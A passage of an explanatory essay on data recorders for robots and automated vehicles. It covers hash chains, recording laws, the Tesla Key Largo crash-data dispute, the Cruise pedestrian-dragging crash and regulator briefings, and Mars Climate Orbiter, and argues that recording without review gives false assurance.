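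In their earlier paper on robot accidents, Winfield and colleagues imagine a care robot that wanders about instead of calling for help while an elderly woman lies on the floor. A log of that incident could meet the draft standard while containing only times and checksums. The draft's own example, which is far more useful, records a wheeled robot turning left, the distance readings from eight sensors, a decision code and the reason "obstacle detected".

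Some freedom to leave fields out is unavoidable, because a robot without a camera can't store images. But the standard could require a field whenever the robot has the relevant part, and it could always require a record of decisions, since every robot of this kind makes them. The paper presents the text as a first draft for comment, so later versions could change this.

Location and detections have no field of their own, so a developer would have to put them in the field reserved for manufacturers, in a format an investigator might be unable to read.

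The suggested rates are also low. With one motor reading every two seconds, there would be a 2.5% chance of recording the inspection drone's motor fault, which lasted a twentieth of a second. Images take up most of the space. The draft's example image is 307,200 bytes, and storing it as hexadecimal text doubles that, so one image every ten seconds would use 5.3 gigabytes a day. A 64-gigabyte card would begin to overwrite its oldest images after 12 days, perhaps before a relative had asked for them.

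### Checksums, hash chains and signatures

An investigator also needs to know whether anyone has altered the record. A checksum is a short number that software calculates from the data. If a failing memory card changes a digit, the stored checksum no longer matches the data.

The draft describes its checksum as a 64-bit value but leaves room for only eight hexadecimal characters, which is 32 bits. A 32-bit checksum would still miss random damage only about once in 4.3 billion cases. The draft also specifies a non-cryptographic function, which is a more serious weakness. Anyone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum and store it with the altered data.

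A record can also contain a mistake and still have a valid checksum. In the draft's sample log, a "Run" command has a timestamp 10.9 seconds earlier than the record before it, probably because somebody copied the time from a previous line, but its checksum would be valid.

A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, also turns data into a short value, but nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same value. In a hash chain, the software calculates each value from the current record and the previous value:

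*h*ₙ = hash(*h*ₙ₋₁, record *n*)

A toy version is small enough to work by hand. Suppose that three of the inspection drone's records give its distance from the conductor as 8.0, 3.1 and 7.9 metres, written as 80, 31 and 79. To get each new value, multiply the previous value by 7, add the record and keep the last two digits. The chain starts from zero:

- Record 1: 7 × 0 + 80 = 80, so the value is 80.
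- Record 2: 7 × 80 + 31 = 591, so the value is 91.
- Record 3: 7 × 91 + 79 = 716, so the value is 16.

A forger changes the distance in record 2 from 3.1 metres to 8.1 to hide how close the drone came to the conductor. The value for record 2 should now be 41, because 7 × 80 + 81 = 641, but the log still contains 91. If the forger replaces the 91 with 41, record 3 no longer fits, because 7 × 41 + 79 = 366 gives 66, while the log contains 16.

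The forger can then also replace the 16 with 66, which makes the whole altered log consistent. Only someone who had kept the original 16 elsewhere could detect the change. A hash chain is therefore much stronger if the machine regularly sends the chain's latest value to an outsider.

That outsider's copy also has to be recent. Deleting record 2 changes the final value to 39, but deleting record 3 leaves a valid chain that ends in 91. Someone who had received the 91 but not the 16 would not notice the deletion.

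The toy function is easy to defeat. If the forger also changes the third distance to 2.9 metres, the final value is 16 again. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, too many for a forger to find such a match by searching.

A recorder can digitally sign its data with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that a holder of the secret key signed exactly that data. An outsider can't forge the signature, but a manufacturer that holds the secret key can sign a second version of the log.

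| Problem | Checksum | Hash chain, latest value held by an outsider | Signature on each record |
|---|---|---|---|
| accidental damage | detects it | detects it | detects it |
| someone edits a record and recalculates | misses it | detects it | detects it, unless the editor has the key |
| someone deletes a record | misses it | detects it | misses it |
| the sensor reading was false | misses it | misses it | misses it |
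| the software never logged the event | misses it | misses it | misses it |

Designers can combine the two methods by signing the latest value of a hash chain, but the last two rows of the table stay the same. When Amazon's MK30 drones wrongly registered a landing in mid-air, a hash chain would have preserved the false height exactly as the software wrote it. If a detector misses a pedestrian, the log has no entry of that detection for the hash chain or signature to protect.

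### Legal duties to record

Most recording rules cover either the few seconds around any car's crash or vehicles that drive themselves. This is how they stood in early December 2026:

| Rule | Status | Signals |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | in force since 2021 | decision state |
| UN Regulation 185, automated driving | adopted June 2026 | "safety-relevant" data; drafts include images |
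| China, GB 44497-2024, automated driving data | in force since 1 January 2026 | body state, decision state, surroundings |
| China, driver assistance standard | applies from 1 January 2027 | includes data recording |
| EU, event data recorders | in all new cars since July 2024 | body state, control signals |
| EU, Regulation 2022/1426, driverless vehicles | in force since 2022 | decision state, including exchanges with remote staff |
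| UK, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | passed; full system planned for 2027 | left to detailed rules |
| US, event data recorders | in force, but the recorder is optional | speed, accelerator and brake |
| US, crash reporting order | latest version took effect June 2025 | location, speed and whether automation was on, in a written report |

Regulation 185, the broadest, requires a data storage system in each vehicle and requires manufacturers to monitor how their vehicles perform on the road (UN News, 2026). During drafting, the working group on recorders agreed to require camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The group also approved definitions for detected objects. Such data could show whether a car had detected the parked truck in the earlier example.

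It is less clear when the regulation takes effect. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, it was expected to take effect within about a month. But governments normally have six months to object under the UN's 1958 agreement on vehicle rules, which points to early 2027. Governments are already preparing amendments. Newly Possible's *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that China joined a proposal in November 2026 to authorise them.

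The United States doesn't belong to the 1958 agreement. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) lists a parallel "global technical regulation", which comes under a separate agreement that the US has joined. The regulation binds American manufacturers only if NHTSA turns it into a US rule.

The Chinese government issued its standard on automated driving data in August 2024, along with two others, according to SESEC's *New Mandatory Standards for Vehicle Cybersecurity, Software Updates, and Automated Driving Data*. A wider safety standard for automated driving follows on 1 July 2027, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*.

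Rules for automated driving don't normally cover cars whose drivers have to supervise the software. China will partly close this gap in January 2027 with rules for such cars. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* reports that these rules will include data recording. The best-known legal dispute over missing vehicle data involved a car of this type.

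### Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. She died, and he was severely injured.

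Within about three minutes, the car had packed its camera video, crash-recorder data and other records into a single file, which Tesla calls a snapshot, and sent it to the company (Electrek, 2025). Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's server confirmed receipt and the car automatically "unlinked" its own copy, which marked it for deletion. Unlinked data usually stays in memory until something overwrites it.

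About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied data from one and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later stated that he had never switched on the other, the Autopilot computer, which contained the snapshot. Tesla withdrew this account after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. Switching it on could have started a software update and destroyed the unlinked file.

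Benavides Leon's family sued in 2021, and in May 2023 the plaintiffs asked Tesla for the crash data. Tesla produced video from the forward camera and diagnostic logs but said it could not find a snapshot. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) gives Tesla's explanation. When a snapshot arrives, Tesla's system indexes it under the identity number of the car's Autopilot computer, then splits it into files and indexes those under a number for the trip. Tesla searched for both numbers, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

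The plaintiffs obtained the two computers from the Highway Patrol in August 2024. That October, five and a half years after the crash, a hacker known online as greentheonly examined a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory. Within minutes he found the missing data and the server's confirmation.

The recovered data showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, which at 62 miles an hour was 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs also said that other log data would prove the radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, almost four seconds before impact. The car had nevertheless planned a path straight through the Tahoe.

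The detections ruled out the explanation that the car had never sensed the Tahoe or the people next to it. Tesla's lawyer said the video proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs' lawyer said it showed that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Both claims could be true, and the jury later divided the blame.

Judge Beth Bloom ruled in April 2025 that Tesla had possessed the snapshot all along. She refused the plaintiffs' request to punish Tesla by deciding the case in their favour, because she found negligence but not enough evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy the data. She also noted that the plaintiffs now had everything they had asked for, three months before the trial. She ordered Tesla to pay their costs of obtaining and analysing the data.

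Trial testimony left it unclear what had happened to Tesla's own copy. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a manager on the Autopilot team said that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" it. A summary of a Law360 report says the manager thought the deletion or move was probably accidental but couldn't explain how it had happened. Both accounts are hard to reconcile with Tesla's admission that it had the data throughout.

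In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% liable and ordered it to pay about $43 million as its share of the compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla (2025) then asked for a new trial, partly because of the arguments about data. It said that its conduct after the crash could not show whether the car was defective, and that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed that the relevant data survived. It also said that Bloom had ruled out the data dispute as a ground for punitive damages but still let the plaintiffs tell the jury that the dispute showed a "consciousness of guilt".

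Tesla's point about defects is reasonable, since losing a file in 2019 doesn't make a car's design worse. It is harder to know how much the dispute influenced the jury. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. On 9 July 2026 it received support from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia, and a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). The appeal was still pending in early December 2026.

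Electrek's article on the appeal says that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, but that order came from a different case. CleanTechnica (2025) quotes the order, which a judge issued under Florida's state rules after Tesla produced 123,000 pages of documents late.

### Existing, kept and available

The snapshot existed within minutes of the crash, and Tesla had a copy before anyone else knew about it. The copy in the car survived by luck, because the police kept the computers for five years and nothing overwrote the unlinked file. Insurers often send badly damaged cars to be scrapped. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises owners to ask their insurer to hold the car until they know what happened.

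Even after the plaintiffs knew what data to look for, they needed a lawsuit, the car's computers and an expert with rare skills to get it. Greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the same data from a crash today. Such controls can protect records from theft and forgery, but they can also leave the manufacturer as the only source.

Rules that require a recorder and a minimum storage period ensure that some data exist and are kept for a while, but access to the data usually depends on other laws. For example, under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if an injured person has a plausible claim. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The duty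 covers only evidence that the manufacturer still has, so it may be of little help once the data are gone.

### Objections to wider access

Recorders can collect a lot of private information. The ethical black box has fields for microphone recordings and camera images, so a care robot with one could record a person's whole day at home. A car's location history shows where its owner sleeps, worships and sees a doctor.

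EU law limits what an event recorder may store. The recorder must leave out the last four digits of the vehicle's identification number and anything else that could identify the car or its owner. Authorities may use the data only for accident research and for approving vehicles. These limits protect drivers but make the data less useful to someone injured in a particular crash.

The US Driver Privacy Act of 2015 gives the car's owner or lessee control of the event recorder's data, with exceptions such as a court order. Angulo did not own the Tesla that hit him, so this right would not have helped him. The Act also covers only the event recorder, not a file like Tesla's snapshot.

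Companies object that detailed records would reveal trade secrets. For instance, a competitor could learn how a planner works from a log of rejected routes and their scores. Under the US crash reporting order, companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential three items that an outsider would often need most: the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for.

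Trade secrecy is a good reason not to publish such logs, but a weaker reason to withhold them from investigators or courts, which can keep them confidential. Bloom, for example, filed her order on the snapshot under seal.

Wider access could also make people less willing to speak openly after an accident. Winfield and colleagues note that aviation usually separates safety investigations from decisions about blame, and that the information investigators gather may not be usable for punishment or legal claims. If robot accident investigations followed the same model, injured people would need a separate right to the machine's data.

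After a crash, a car could send its file to the manufacturer and only a cryptographic hash of the file to a regulator. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the video or the software. In the Key Largo case, it would have shown from the first night that a file existed, and the plaintiffs could later have used it to check that the file they recovered was the same one. They would still have needed a court to obtain the file, and Tesla could still have lost its copy.

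## Recording without interpretation, and the false assurance it gives

A hash can prove that a file existed on the night of a crash, but not that anyone had opened it. False assurance is confidence that someone is watching a system, when that confidence rests on the existence of data and not on anyone's understanding of them. The argument behind it is short: we record everything, so if something went wrong, we would know. That follows only if five conditions hold:

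1. The failure leaves a trace in the data.
2. The company keeps the trace.
3. A person or a program examines it in time.
4. Whoever examines it recognises what it means.
5. Someone acts on it.

Recording equipment captures data and may preserve it, but software and staff have to find, review and interpret it. Tesla couldn't find its snapshot of the Key Largo crash, nobody at Uber is known to have watched the video of its operator looking down, and a Waymo agent answered "No" when asked about a school bus that was loading children.

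### Multiplying the conditions

Suppose a company records nearly everything its robots do. The figures below are invented. Each is the chance that a condition holds given that all the earlier ones do, so multiplying them is correct even if the steps affect one another.

| Condition | Chance that it holds | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The failure leaves a trace | 99% | 99% |
| The company keeps the trace | 80% | 79% |
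| Someone examines it in time | 50% | 40% |
| They recognise what it means | 70% | 28% |
| Someone acts | 90% | 25% |

This company records 99% of its failures but deals with only 24.9% of them. Better recorders would hardly help, because capturing the last 1% would raise that share to just 25.2%. Examining 90% of the recorded failures in time, instead of 50%, would raise it to 45%.

Adding signals also helps less than it might seem. If two signals each had an independent 25% chance of leading to action, at least one would do so 44% of the time. If both appear on a screen that somebody checks in time in only half of cases, the figure is 37.5%, and it can't exceed 50% however many signals the company adds to that screen.

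Whether someone reads a recording in time depends on what it is for. An engineer who opens it a month after a crash can still use it for a redesign, but it is far too late to help with a rescue.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise (2024) released two studies of the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the company's response, using 88 interviews and more than 205,000 documents, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's behaviour in a partly redacted appendix. Koopman (2024) merged their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He advises readers to assume that both studies present Cruise as favourably as possible, because the company wanted to win back regulators and the public.

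At 9:29 p.m. the empty Cruise car pulled away from a traffic light beside a Nissan with a human driver. A woman crossing the far side of the junction against the signal walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

Cruise's software had been tracking the pedestrian for more than half a minute. It predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for what would happen if they collided. Within a second of the Nissan hitting her, the tracking became patchy.

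Koopman and Exponent disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that the car had to start braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, when she landed in its lane. That left no time to detect her and decide to brake, so avoiding her was possible only in theory. The car began braking 0.25 seconds before the impact and hit her at 18.6 mph. Koopman also objects that the car had sped up while she was in the crosswalk ahead of it, which left it less time to react to anything unexpected.

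### A side impact and a faulty sensor

After the bumper touched her, the car's collision detector located her using the latest position from the tracking software. By then the lidars could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the detector placed her beside the car and classified the crash as a side impact.

That label determined what the car did next. After a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop, but Cruise had programmed it to respond to this kind of side impact by pulling over to the outermost lane. Although it was already in that lane, its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software treated the position as unsuitable.

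The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and started moving again 0.05 seconds later, with the woman underneath. The left side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. Exponent says that an alert human driver would have been aware of an impact and not driven on without checking.

Her body resisted the car's movement, and a wheel began to slip. Two seconds later the mismatch in wheel rotation put the car into a fault mode, and it came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. (Exponent attributes the mismatch to the left rear wheel, while Koopman describes the left front wheel spinning.) According to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the car had flagged a failed wheel speed sensor. Without that flag it might have kept going for up to 100 feet.

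The sensor hadn't failed. Its data contained a trace of the trapped woman, and software examined that data within seconds and stopped the car without identifying what was wrong. This worked because stopping happens to be a good response to both a broken sensor and a person under the car. At other levels on Cruise's fault scale, a car finishes its trip or pulls over first. If Cruise's engineers had assigned this fault to one of those levels, the car could have responded to the same signal by dragging her to the kerb.

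### What the remote staff saw

Cruise's remote assistants worked in Arizona and didn't supervise the cars continuously. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, writes that the car requested guidance after the impact but moved without waiting for it. According to his longer analysis, the car connected to remote assistance within five seconds of the impact. An assistant might then have had about four seconds before the car's final stop, and the dragging had already begun. A rule that the car must stay still after hitting a person until somebody clears it to move would have prevented the dragging, but more attentive staff could hardly have done so.

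It is unclear how much the agents understood. A Cruise employee interviewed some of them more than a week later. According to the notes, one had seen the woman land on the car's hood and said "You could see and hear the bumps". Another had seen the car already pulling over. Koopman infers that the remote staff seemed to know of the dragging almost immediately. The notes don't quite support that, since the bumps could have come from the first run-over, and someone can watch a car pull over without realising that a person is beneath it. Quinn Emanuel learned of these two agents only after Cruise had laid them off. One declined an interview and the other didn't reply, so the firm could not settle the matter.

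The day after the crash, NHTSA asked whether remote staff could detect that the pedestrian was trapped. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, said that they could and that the sensors could too. Exponent found that the software never tracked her after the impact, which contradicts Wood's claim about the sensors unless he meant only that a camera had her legs in view.

An agent who was on shift that evening told Mathews (2024, *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup…*) that nobody from Cruise had ever asked them about it.

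### Nine hours to a video

By the next morning Cruise had at least five records of the crash:

| Record | Available from | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 3-second video with sound | 9:29 p.m. | the collision |
| Data from the first remote session | within seconds | the car's path, including the move after its first stop |
| 14-second video | 9:32 p.m. | the Nissan hitting the woman and the Cruise car hitting her, but not the dragging |
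| More than 100 photos and videos from the scene | 2:23 a.m. | a trail of blood towards the car |
| 45-second video from nine cameras | 2:14 a.m. | the whole event, with the dragging in one side view |

Koopman says the shortest clip covers only the collision, but according to Luu's notes it covers the three seconds afterward. If the notes are right, the clip's last second would show the car starting to move again.

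Early news reports left out the Nissan and blamed the Cruise car. The 14-second video proved them wrong, and managers spent much of the night deciding how to use it. The video was enough to show who had caused the accident, which was the question managers were asking, but it could not show what the car did next. Staff first rated the crash as minor and took two hours to move it to the most serious level.

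A contractor at the scene had found blood and pieces of skin two to three car lengths from where the car stopped. Cruise had him bring in his phone instead of uploading his pictures to the usual channel, and he assumed this was to protect the woman's privacy. From 5:11 a.m., more than 100 employees opened the database that held the pictures, but the database can't show whether any of them looked at the pictures.

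Cruise couldn't get the full video until the car reached its facility at 1:30 a.m. The video was ready at 2:14, but Cruise's system notified staff only when all of the car's data had finished uploading, at 6:28, nearly nine hours after the crash. Getting the car back took about four of those hours, and extracting the video took 44 minutes. The other four and a quarter hours were spent waiting for a notification that the system could have sent at 2:14.

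Wood worked it out sooner, without the video. At 3:45 a.m. he wrote in the crisis channel, which then had 77 members, that during the first remote session the car had stopped almost beside the Nissan and then driven another one or two car lengths. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car while it moved. "I believe so," Wood replied, and added that you could see the car's video moving vertically.

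The data Wood used had existed for more than six hours. Quinn Emanuel found no employee who had opened it before him, though Koopman points out that the remote staff were contractors, so this doesn't rule them out. Two people also recalled someone mentioning the dragging in the online crisis meeting, and one of them placed it before 4 a.m. Mathews gives a simpler account, in which employees learned of the dragging by reviewing the full footage. That may be true of most of them, but Wood sent his message almost three hours before employees had a link to the footage.

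At 6:25 a.m. Cruise's chief operating officer wrote to colleagues that the car had moved before the remote staff connected. If so, the session data must include some seconds from before the connection. Otherwise, the staff had a live view of part of the dragging.

### Telling the regulators

By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. They had to tell the authorities, and they planned to do it by playing the full video and waiting for questions. Interviewees often said, "The video speaks for itself."

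It was a poor plan, partly because Wood's home internet connection kept interrupting the playback. The vice-president who briefed the mayor's office had not known about the dragging, and first noticed the car move again while showing the video. She said the mayor's adviser noticed the movement too, but did not ask about dragging. NHTSA's staff did not see the whole video clearly, and Cruise's team did not describe the missing part. The video played properly in only one meeting, with the city's transport, police and fire departments, and officials there noticed the dragging and asked about it. Koopman adds that emergency responders regularly deal with crash analysis, so they may also have known what to look for.

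NHTSA received its own copy that afternoon and learned of the dragging from it. Cruise's written report, filed an hour later, didn't mention the dragging, and the paralegal who drafted the report said he hadn't known about it. The press office was still telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, although its senior staff knew otherwise.

Two matters remain in dispute: whether Cruise offered the full video to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), and whether it intended to mislead regulators. Cruise's employees say they offered the video and the CPUC declined. In a declaration filed by the CPUC (2023), a staff member says that Cruise's representative neither showed nor offered any video. On intent, Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish a plan to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal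 charge of providing a false record with intent to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024).

Cruise kept its cars on the road at first after it learned of the dragging. Safety staff asked at midday whether to ground the fleet, and the chief executive decided against it, calling the crash an "edge case". California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later.

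### Mars Climate Orbiter

Cruise's managers went hours without looking at the right data. In 1999 NASA's navigators looked at theirs for months and still lost a spacecraft.

Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite, disappeared on arrival at Mars on 23 September 1999. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss to a file of thruster data. The spacecraft controlled its attitude with flywheels and occasionally fired its thrusters to remove the flywheels' built-up spin. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path. Ground software should have reported these pushes in newton-seconds but used pound-force seconds, and one pound-force is 4.45 newtons. A push of 10 newton-seconds would have appeared in the file as 2.2, so the navigators' model allowed for less than a quarter of it. The firings were also 10 to 14 times more frequent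 than the navigators expected.

Warning signs appeared in the data throughout the flight. Navigators measured the spacecraft's speed from the Doppler shift, the change in its radio signal's frequency caused by its motion. The firings made the measured shift differ from the expected one. Staff noticed these differences, called residuals, but "only informally reported" them, in NASA's words. As the spacecraft approached Mars, the navigators calculated its path in three ways. The calculation based on Doppler data alone repeatedly put the spacecraft closer to the planet than the others did, and nobody resolved the discrepancy.

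The last planned course correction aimed for a closest approach of 226 kilometres. In the following week the estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110. The spacecraft could survive down to 80 kilometres, but calculations after the loss put its actual closest approach at 57. An alarm set to go off when the estimate reached 80 kilometres would not have gone off, although the estimate had halved in about two weeks.

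On 27 September, four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft's engineers about the discrepancies. The unit error was discovered two days later.

The investigation board's second report explains why this hadn't happened earlier. The project had a formal procedure for reporting anomalies, but not everyone used it. When the board asked who the mission manager was, people hesitated. NASA concludes that disciplined reporting might have exposed the navigation problem and kept it open until someone resolved it.

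The navigators had to judge this discrepancy among all the others, without knowing, as the board later did, that it was the one that mattered. They did examine the trace in time and recognise that something didn't fit, but no rule required anyone to explain the mismatch before the spacecraft reached Mars.

### What plain recording is good for

Data that nobody understands when it is recorded can be valuable later. Exponent could reconstruct the San Francisco crash to the hundredth of a second because the car had stored what its software computed. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and stated that the car would have stayed still with the new software, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). NHTSA also analysed 2,759 other reports that Cruise had identified, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian and five involved a collision.

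Recordings also provide examples for retraining. According to Koopman, Cruise's software had apparently never been trained on images of legs sticking out from under a car. After 2 October the company had such images from its own side camera. Somebody still has to find and label them, but they can take weeks over it.

The evidence on deterrence is more mixed. People may behave better if they know that a record exists, but they seem to improve much more when someone reviews it. In a trial that Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski published in 2011, two US trucking companies fitted cameras that saved a clip whenever a truck braked or swerved hard. For the first few weeks, managers could not see the clips. After they began to review them and coach the drivers, the rate of risky events fell by more than a third at one company and by about half at the other. The trial had no period without cameras,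 so it can't show whether recording alone had already helped.

All these benefits are for future pedestrians and spacecraft. A company that wants them can reasonably record everything and read it later, but it can't claim that the recordings protect people today.

### Testing whether anyone understands the data

Evidence on how to turn records into understanding comes mostly from accidents and from other industries. Four practices follow from it.

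People look at data differently when they have a specific question to answer. Cruise's managers asked who hit the woman first, and found out within minutes. If their checklist had included "Did the car move after the impact?", they could have answered it from the remote session data before ten o'clock. One of the company's engineers noted that people didn't need technical data for this. They could compare the car's position in its own video with its final position in a clip on social media.

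Each signal needs an owner who is responsible for opening the record, explaining anything odd in it and passing the explanation on. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's response had "no captain of the ship", and NASA's board kept asking who was in charge. Koopman recommends scripted handovers between remote staff and the crisis team, with a log of what each told the other. These recommendations are sensible, but they rest on individual failures, and neither investigation compared teams that had these arrangements with teams that didn't.

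*Drills with planted faults* have experimental support. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. The group later found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback helped people when targets became rare again. Similarly, airport software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reports them.

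A robot company could do the same by altering a replay of old telemetry, for example by adding Cruise's pattern of wheel slip to an ordinary trip. It should alter the raw signals and let the alarm software react, because a planted alarm tests only the person who answers it. Twenty drills give only a rough estimate of how often staff recognise faults. If they recognise 14, their true rate could be anywhere from about 46 to 88%, and even 20 out of 20 is compatible with missing one fault in seven. Drills also measure performance only on faults that somebody has thought of, and Cruise's staff called the San Francisco crash an "insane hypothetical".

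Rehearsing a plan also shows whether people can use it. Cruise had a written procedure for serious incidents, but at least one employee said the team abandoned it that night because it was "too manually intensive". A rehearsal could have revealed that problem before a real incident.

A company can measure how long it takes to understand an event by recording when the event happened, when the data became available, when someone opened them and when someone first stated correctly what had happened. In the Cruise dragging, that correct statement came at least six hours after the event. Breaking the delay into parts shows what to fix. At Cruise, a notification for each finished video would have saved more time than any improvement to the upload. An average has to include the events that nobody understood, for instance by counting them at the longest possible time, because leaving them out would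 make a team that misses every difficult case look fast.

The same records can replace the invented percentages with real ones. The company needs a list of failures from a source other than its own monitoring, such as complaints, police reports or other people's cameras. Suppose it collects 40 and follows each one through its systems. It might find that all 40 left a trace, 32 traces still exist, and someone opened 16 in time, understood 11 and acted on 10. It would then know that it acts on about a quarter of such failures, and that it misses more of them because nobody opens the stored data in time than for any other reason.
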